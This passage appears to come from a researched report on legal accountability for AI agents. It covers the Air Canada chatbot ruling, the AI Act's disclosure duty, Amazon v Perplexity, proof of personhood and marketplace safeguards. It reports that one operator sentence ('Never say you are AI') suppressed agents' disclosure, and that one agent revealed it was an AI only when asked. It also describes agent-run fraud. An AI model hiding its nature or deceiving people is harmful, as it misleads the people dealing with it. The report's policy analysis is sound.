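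Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 instead of C$979.48, so the tribunal awarded him the C$650.88 difference plus interest and fees, C$812.02 in total.

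The tribunal found Air Canada liable for *negligent misrepresentation*, not for breaking a contractual promise made by the chatbot. Negligent misrepresentation requires a duty of care, a false or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance on it, and a resulting loss. Dennis can show the false statement, his reliance and his $18 loss. The duty is less certain, because the tribunal based it on the relationship between a company and its customer, and Ruth is a private person who hired someone once. It's also unclear what she did carelessly, other than trust a product that many people use.

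Air Canada also defended itself badly, giving the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked and relying on contract terms it didn't supply. Other courts don't have to follow the decision, and an operator with logs and a good lawyer might do better.

JURIST has a stronger argument about liability for carelessness, which depends on what a person should have foreseen. An agent with a broad goal can produce a statement that its operator never wrote and couldn't have predicted. The resulting gap in liability affects claims based on fault, including the criminal charges that Krook examines, but not the claim for the unpaid $25, because someone who breaks a contract owes the money even if they weren't careless.

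In practice, Dennis may struggle to find Ruth, and a claim may not be worth making. He has only a display name to go on and is owed $25. Moffatt had a screenshot, a named airline and a loss of several hundred dollars, and his tribunal fees alone came to C$125.

### Is Dennis an employee?

If Dennis queued for four hours, his $25 would come to $6.25 an hour. A minimum wage would help him only if the law classed him as an employee or something close to it. JURIST reports that courts still disagree about how to class ride-hailing drivers. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that Uber drivers were "workers" entitled to the minimum wage, largely because Uber controlled their fares, routes and access to the app. An appeals court in Amsterdam ruled the opposite way on similar drivers in January 2026.

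The commentary argues that agents strengthen the case that the people they hire are employees, because few things specify a task as exactly as a machine that can't make exceptions. But some agents can make exceptions, and Luna made them for almost everyone. Specifying a result exactly also isn't the same as controlling how the work is done. A customer who orders a cake of a certain size doesn't employ the baker. Dennis took one job, chose how to travel and could have declined, so he looks like an independent contractor. Someone who ran errands for an agent every day, at times and prices it set, would have a stronger claim to be an employee of the operator or perhaps the marketplace.

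The shop in San Francisco raises no such doubt, because Andon Labs formally employs the staff. For them the more important issue is how far an employer may leave decisions to software. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation has since 2018 given people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly serious way. There are exceptions, such as decisions necessary for a contract, but the person can then ask for a human to review the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that an automated credit score could itself count as such a decision if a lender relied heavily on it. An employer therefore can't avoid the rule just by having someone click "approve" on the software's decision.

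If Luna's employee had worked in Stockholm, the lab could have argued that people made the decision, since its staff kept prompting Luna after the agent recommended only a warning. Mona's choice of baristas is closer to what the regulation restricts, and a rejected applicant might have been entitled to a review by a person. The regulation exempts purely personal and household activity, so it probably wouldn't help someone who wasn't chosen for an errand by a private person's agent.

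### Must an agent disclose that it is an AI?

The main rule in Europe is Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) distinguish a system's *provider* from its *deployer*. The provider develops the system and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name, while the deployer decides to use it and for what purpose. An operator is usually a deployer, but one that builds its own agent can be both.

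| Duty in Article 50 | Who has it | Where an agent might trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| Design the system so that people learn they are dealing with an AI | Provider | A job interview by phone |
| Mark generated content so that software can detect it | Provider | A photograph made for an advert |
| Tell people about emotion recognition or biometric categorisation | Deployer | A sales call that judges the customer's mood from their voice |
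| Label deepfakes and unreviewed text on matters of public interest | Deployer | A fake video of a real politician |

The first duty is the one that matters to Dennis. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* names AI agents as an example of systems the duty can cover and gives four conditions for it to apply. The system must count as AI, be designed for a real two-way exchange, communicate directly without a human intermediary, and deal with a natural person. The duty doesn't cover two agents haggling with each other, or an agent that drafts messages for Ruth to copy and send herself. If she only presses "approve" before the agent sends them, it is harder to tell whether the agent is communicating directly.

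The person must be told that they are dealing with an AI from the start of the first interaction, unless this is already obvious to an average, reasonably well-informed and observant person. Disclosing it only when asked, as Luna did in its interviews, isn't enough. Luna worked in San Francisco, where the rule doesn't apply, and the Stockholm café opened in April, before the duty began. If Mona interviews a barista now, Andon Labs probably has to make sure the applicant knows from the start that Mona is an AI.

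The 2026 Omnibus, a package of changes to the AI Act, did not change this duty. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) identifies the package as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force in late July. Within Article 50, it delayed only the requirement to mark generated content. Systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to comply, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that the delay doesn't cover systems that interact directly with people. The marks would be of little use to Dennis, who would need software to detect them.

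Article 50 makes the provider responsible for telling people they are dealing with an AI, but the *RealityTest* experiments showed that an operator can suppress this disclosure with a single sentence. Under the Commission's guidelines, people must be effectively informed throughout the system's life, whoever deploys it. A product whose notice disappears when an operator writes "Never say you are AI" would seem to fail that standard. But the guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

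The deployer's duties don't apply to private users unless they use the system professionally, for example by regularly earning money from it. If Ruth buys a finished agent from a company, the company must still build in the notice. It's less clear who the provider is if she assembles one from OpenClaw and another company's model. The Act's exemption for open-source software doesn't cover systems that fall under Article 50. But OpenClaw's developers supply neither the model nor the finished agent, the model's maker may not know which harness runs it, and Ruth isn't offering the agent to anyone else.

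Marketplaces have even fewer duties. Under the guidelines, a platform that only passes on other people's AI content is not a deployer and is only encouraged to help preserve the marking. National authorities enforce Article 50 with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but the fines would not compensate Dennis.

### When a website refuses agents

Disclosure rules protect people who deal with an agent, but website owners also want to know when an agent visits, often so that they can block it. Amazon's case against the AI company Perplexity is the main American test of whether they may block agents. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and place orders. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon objected, and Perplexity declined to send a *user-agent string*, a short text that would have let Amazon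 recognise and block the assistant.

Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a judge temporarily barred the assistant from Amazon's site. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the ban. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), it was the first appeals court to decide how the hacking law applies to such agents.

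The court's reasoning depended on who "accesses" a computer. The judges called Perplexity's assistant "a tool, not a person", in a passage quoted by McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. On the facts before them, the customer, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's servers by using the assistant. The judges were also reluctant to interpret a criminal law in a way that might make ordinary users of agents criminals.

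This agrees with the 1999 Act and *Moffatt* that the software isn't responsible for its own acts. But they don't all hold the same kind of party responsible. Air Canada had to answer for a chatbot it offered to customers, whereas Perplexity escaped the hacking claim because its customers, rather than the company, were using the tool. The appeals court stressed that it had not decided whether Perplexity might be liable for other wrongs.

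The ruling also depends on how this assistant worked. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that the makers of agents with more autonomy, or more direct contact with a website's servers, could still be liable under the same laws. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman expects courts to look closely at what a provider does to help its users. He recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster won against a company whose software helped ticket brokers buy up scarce seats. A provider could do enough to become the responsible party, though no court has yet clearly said how much that is.

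MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the appeals court left its decision in place on 10 September. The court had said in a footnote that Amazon could still use its terms of service to control how customers reach its site, and Amazon then tried this. On 20 September, Amazon began blocking Meta's agent Muse, with a message that unauthorised agents broke the conditions its customers had accepted. The next day it filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes both moves as relying on contract law.

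At a hearing on 20 November, the judge suggested that at least one claim about the conduct of Perplexity's own employees might survive, according to *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026). *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026), dated 1 December, reports the latest ruling. The judge dismissed part of the amended suit but let Amazon continue with its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads, which it still has to prove.

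Amazon says Meta's agent Muse doesn't identify itself and seems to store customers' login details, though Meta says Muse can't see passwords. An Amazon spokesperson compared agents to food delivery apps, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is reasonable, but Amazon also gains by keeping agents out. Perplexity argues that Amazon wants to protect its advertising, which agents don't look at, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

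This kind of rule leaves little gap in responsibility when the operator is a private person, because a customer who has accepted the conditions breaks them by sending an agent. Goldman worries that such terms could expose people to serious legal risk if they don't first check that every site allows agents, and few people read the conditions of every shop they visit.

### Proving that an account belongs to a person

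Laws that hold an operator responsible are of little use if one operator can hide behind thousands of accounts. Proof of personhood is meant to prevent this with a credential showing that an account belongs to a real, distinct human, ideally without revealing which one.

First an *issuer*, such as a government office or a company, checks that someone exists and hasn't already received a credential. It might inspect a passport or scan part of the body. The best-known private scheme, World, which OpenAI's Sam Altman co-founded, photographs people's irises. The person's phone creates a secret number *s*, and the issuer adds a scrambled version of it to a list. When a website later asks for proof, the phone produces a *zero-knowledge proof*, a calculation that shows the secret belongs to someone on the list without revealing the secret or the person's place there.

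The site also needs to notice if the same person comes back for a second account. The phone therefore sends a code

n = H(s, d),

where *d* is the name of the website and *H* is a hash function, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. Dennis would always produce the same code at one marketplace, so it could limit him to one account or keep him out after a ban. He would produce a different code at another marketplace, and the two sites couldn't match them.

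Requiring a proof-of-personhood credential, issued once per person, would stop one person from easily opening 5,000 accounts. On Moltbook, about 17,000 human accounts were linked to a claimed 1.5 million agents, a number that a limit of one or two agents per person would have ruled out. But the credential proves only that a human enrolled at some point. The holder could give it to an agent, whose messages would then all appear to come from a verified human.

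A well-designed scheme reveals very little to websites, but the issuer still needs some way to check people. If someone's iris scan is stolen, they can't replace it as they could a password. People without passports or suitable phones may be unable to enrol, and a lifetime ban is severe if the site made a mistake. Checks can also exclude whole countries. When JURIST's commentator registered with RentAHuman from Iran, the site told him that bounties weren't available there and cited no law.

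### Tracing an agent to its operator

An agent identifier openly marks an account as software and can be traced to whoever is responsible for it. The user-agent string is the simplest version, but any program can send a false one. A digital signature, like those in AP2, is harder to fake. The company that supplies Ruth's agent would check who she is and give the agent a key for signing each listing and message. Dennis would then see which company supplied the agent.

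The company could keep Ruth's name private and release it to Dennis only if he produced evidence of an unpaid debt or a court ordered it. It could also switch off the key if the agent had left several workers unpaid. Signed payment authorisations work similarly for purchases, but Ruth's permission to spend $25 wouldn't prove who wrote the false description of the parcel.

Identifiers mostly control agents whose operators are willing to use them. A fraudster can run an open-weight model on a private computer, leave out the signature and pose as a person. A website that refused all unsigned traffic would need some way to recognise ordinary people and let them through, so the two kinds of credential depend on each other. Even an accurate identifier shows only whose agent it was. Finding out who chose the false description would still require checking Ruth's instructions and the agent's logs.

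The agent's company would hold a record of which websites its customers' agents visited, which advertisers, thieves and the police would all value. Clearly labeling agents also makes them easier to block. Amazon, for example, could block every signed shopping agent, including one used by a person who can't operate a mouse. This gives operators a reason to hide their agents, so a disclosure rule would work better if websites had to make exceptions for people who depend on agents.

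### What a marketplace can require

A marketplace could solve much of Dennis's problem without new cryptography, because it already controls the listing and the money. As Mehta and Deshkumar proposed, it could label each bounty to show applicants whether it came through the web page, the API or MCP. Dennis would then know that software posted the job, but an operator could avoid the label by having an agent use an ordinary browser. The marketplace could also screen new listings.

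Escrow would protect Dennis better if the marketplace locked the whole fee before publishing the job and set a deadline for both sides. Suppose the deadline is three days. Dennis uploads his photograph on Monday, and Ruth's agent has until Thursday to accept it or give a reason for rejecting it. If the agent does nothing, Dennis gets the $25 automatically, so Ruth no longer saves money when her agent fails to respond.

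This doesn't help someone who does the work while applying, as with the unpaid Instagram follow. The marketplace would also have to ban jobs that demand results before acceptance, or lock a payment for each applicant. A dishonest worker could also exploit a deadline by uploading a fake photograph and hoping that the agent fails to check it in time, as agents that forget orders and handbooks may well do.

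Someone has to decide disputes, and that accounts for most of the cost. If a reviewer earns $30 an hour and needs 20 minutes, each dispute costs $10. If 5% of jobs are disputed, the average is 50 cents a job, which is 2% of Dennis's $25 but half of a $1 bounty. Proper review would therefore eliminate many of the smallest jobs. Some of those were paid follows and fake comments, but others were probably the only jobs a worker in a poor country could get.

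The marketplace would also have to know who its requesters are, so that a banned one couldn't return under another name. More checks usually mean that workers have to upload more documents. Christopher Helm could read RentAHuman's internal data without a password, so if a rule had made the site collect passports, he might have been able to read those too.

### Credentials for rent

People can lend or sell any of these credentials. A stranger could rent Dennis's proof of personhood, open an operator account in his name or pay him to place bounties. Marketplaces where agents hire people make this easier, and one bounty in the February sample was for help with one-time login codes.

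Having to rent a credential would deter a fraudster less when the account can earn more. In the earlier invented example, an agent kept $500 from one target in 1,000, an average of 50 cents per conversation, and a $90 profile that reached 200 people used up the whole profit. Renting a credential for another $50 adds 25 cents to the cost of each conversation, so the fraud loses money. If each victim loses $5,000 instead, the average income is $5 per conversation and the rent hardly matters. Credentials should therefore work better against fake followers and mass sign-ups than against investment fraud.

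A site can ask for a fingerprint or a live video at every login. A fraudster using a borrowed identity would then have to pay its owner each time, but honest users would also have to prove themselves at every login. The check wouldn't stop a fraudster who controls the identity's owner. Romance-fraud compounds hold hundreds of trafficked workers, and the people who run the compounds could force each worker to enrol and log in.

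The code that allows a site to ban one person permanently limits how often a fraudster can use each credential. But the ban falls on the person who lent the credential. If Dennis rents out his credential for $50 and the renter cheats a hundred people, the marketplace will ban Dennis, and the police will probably question him first.
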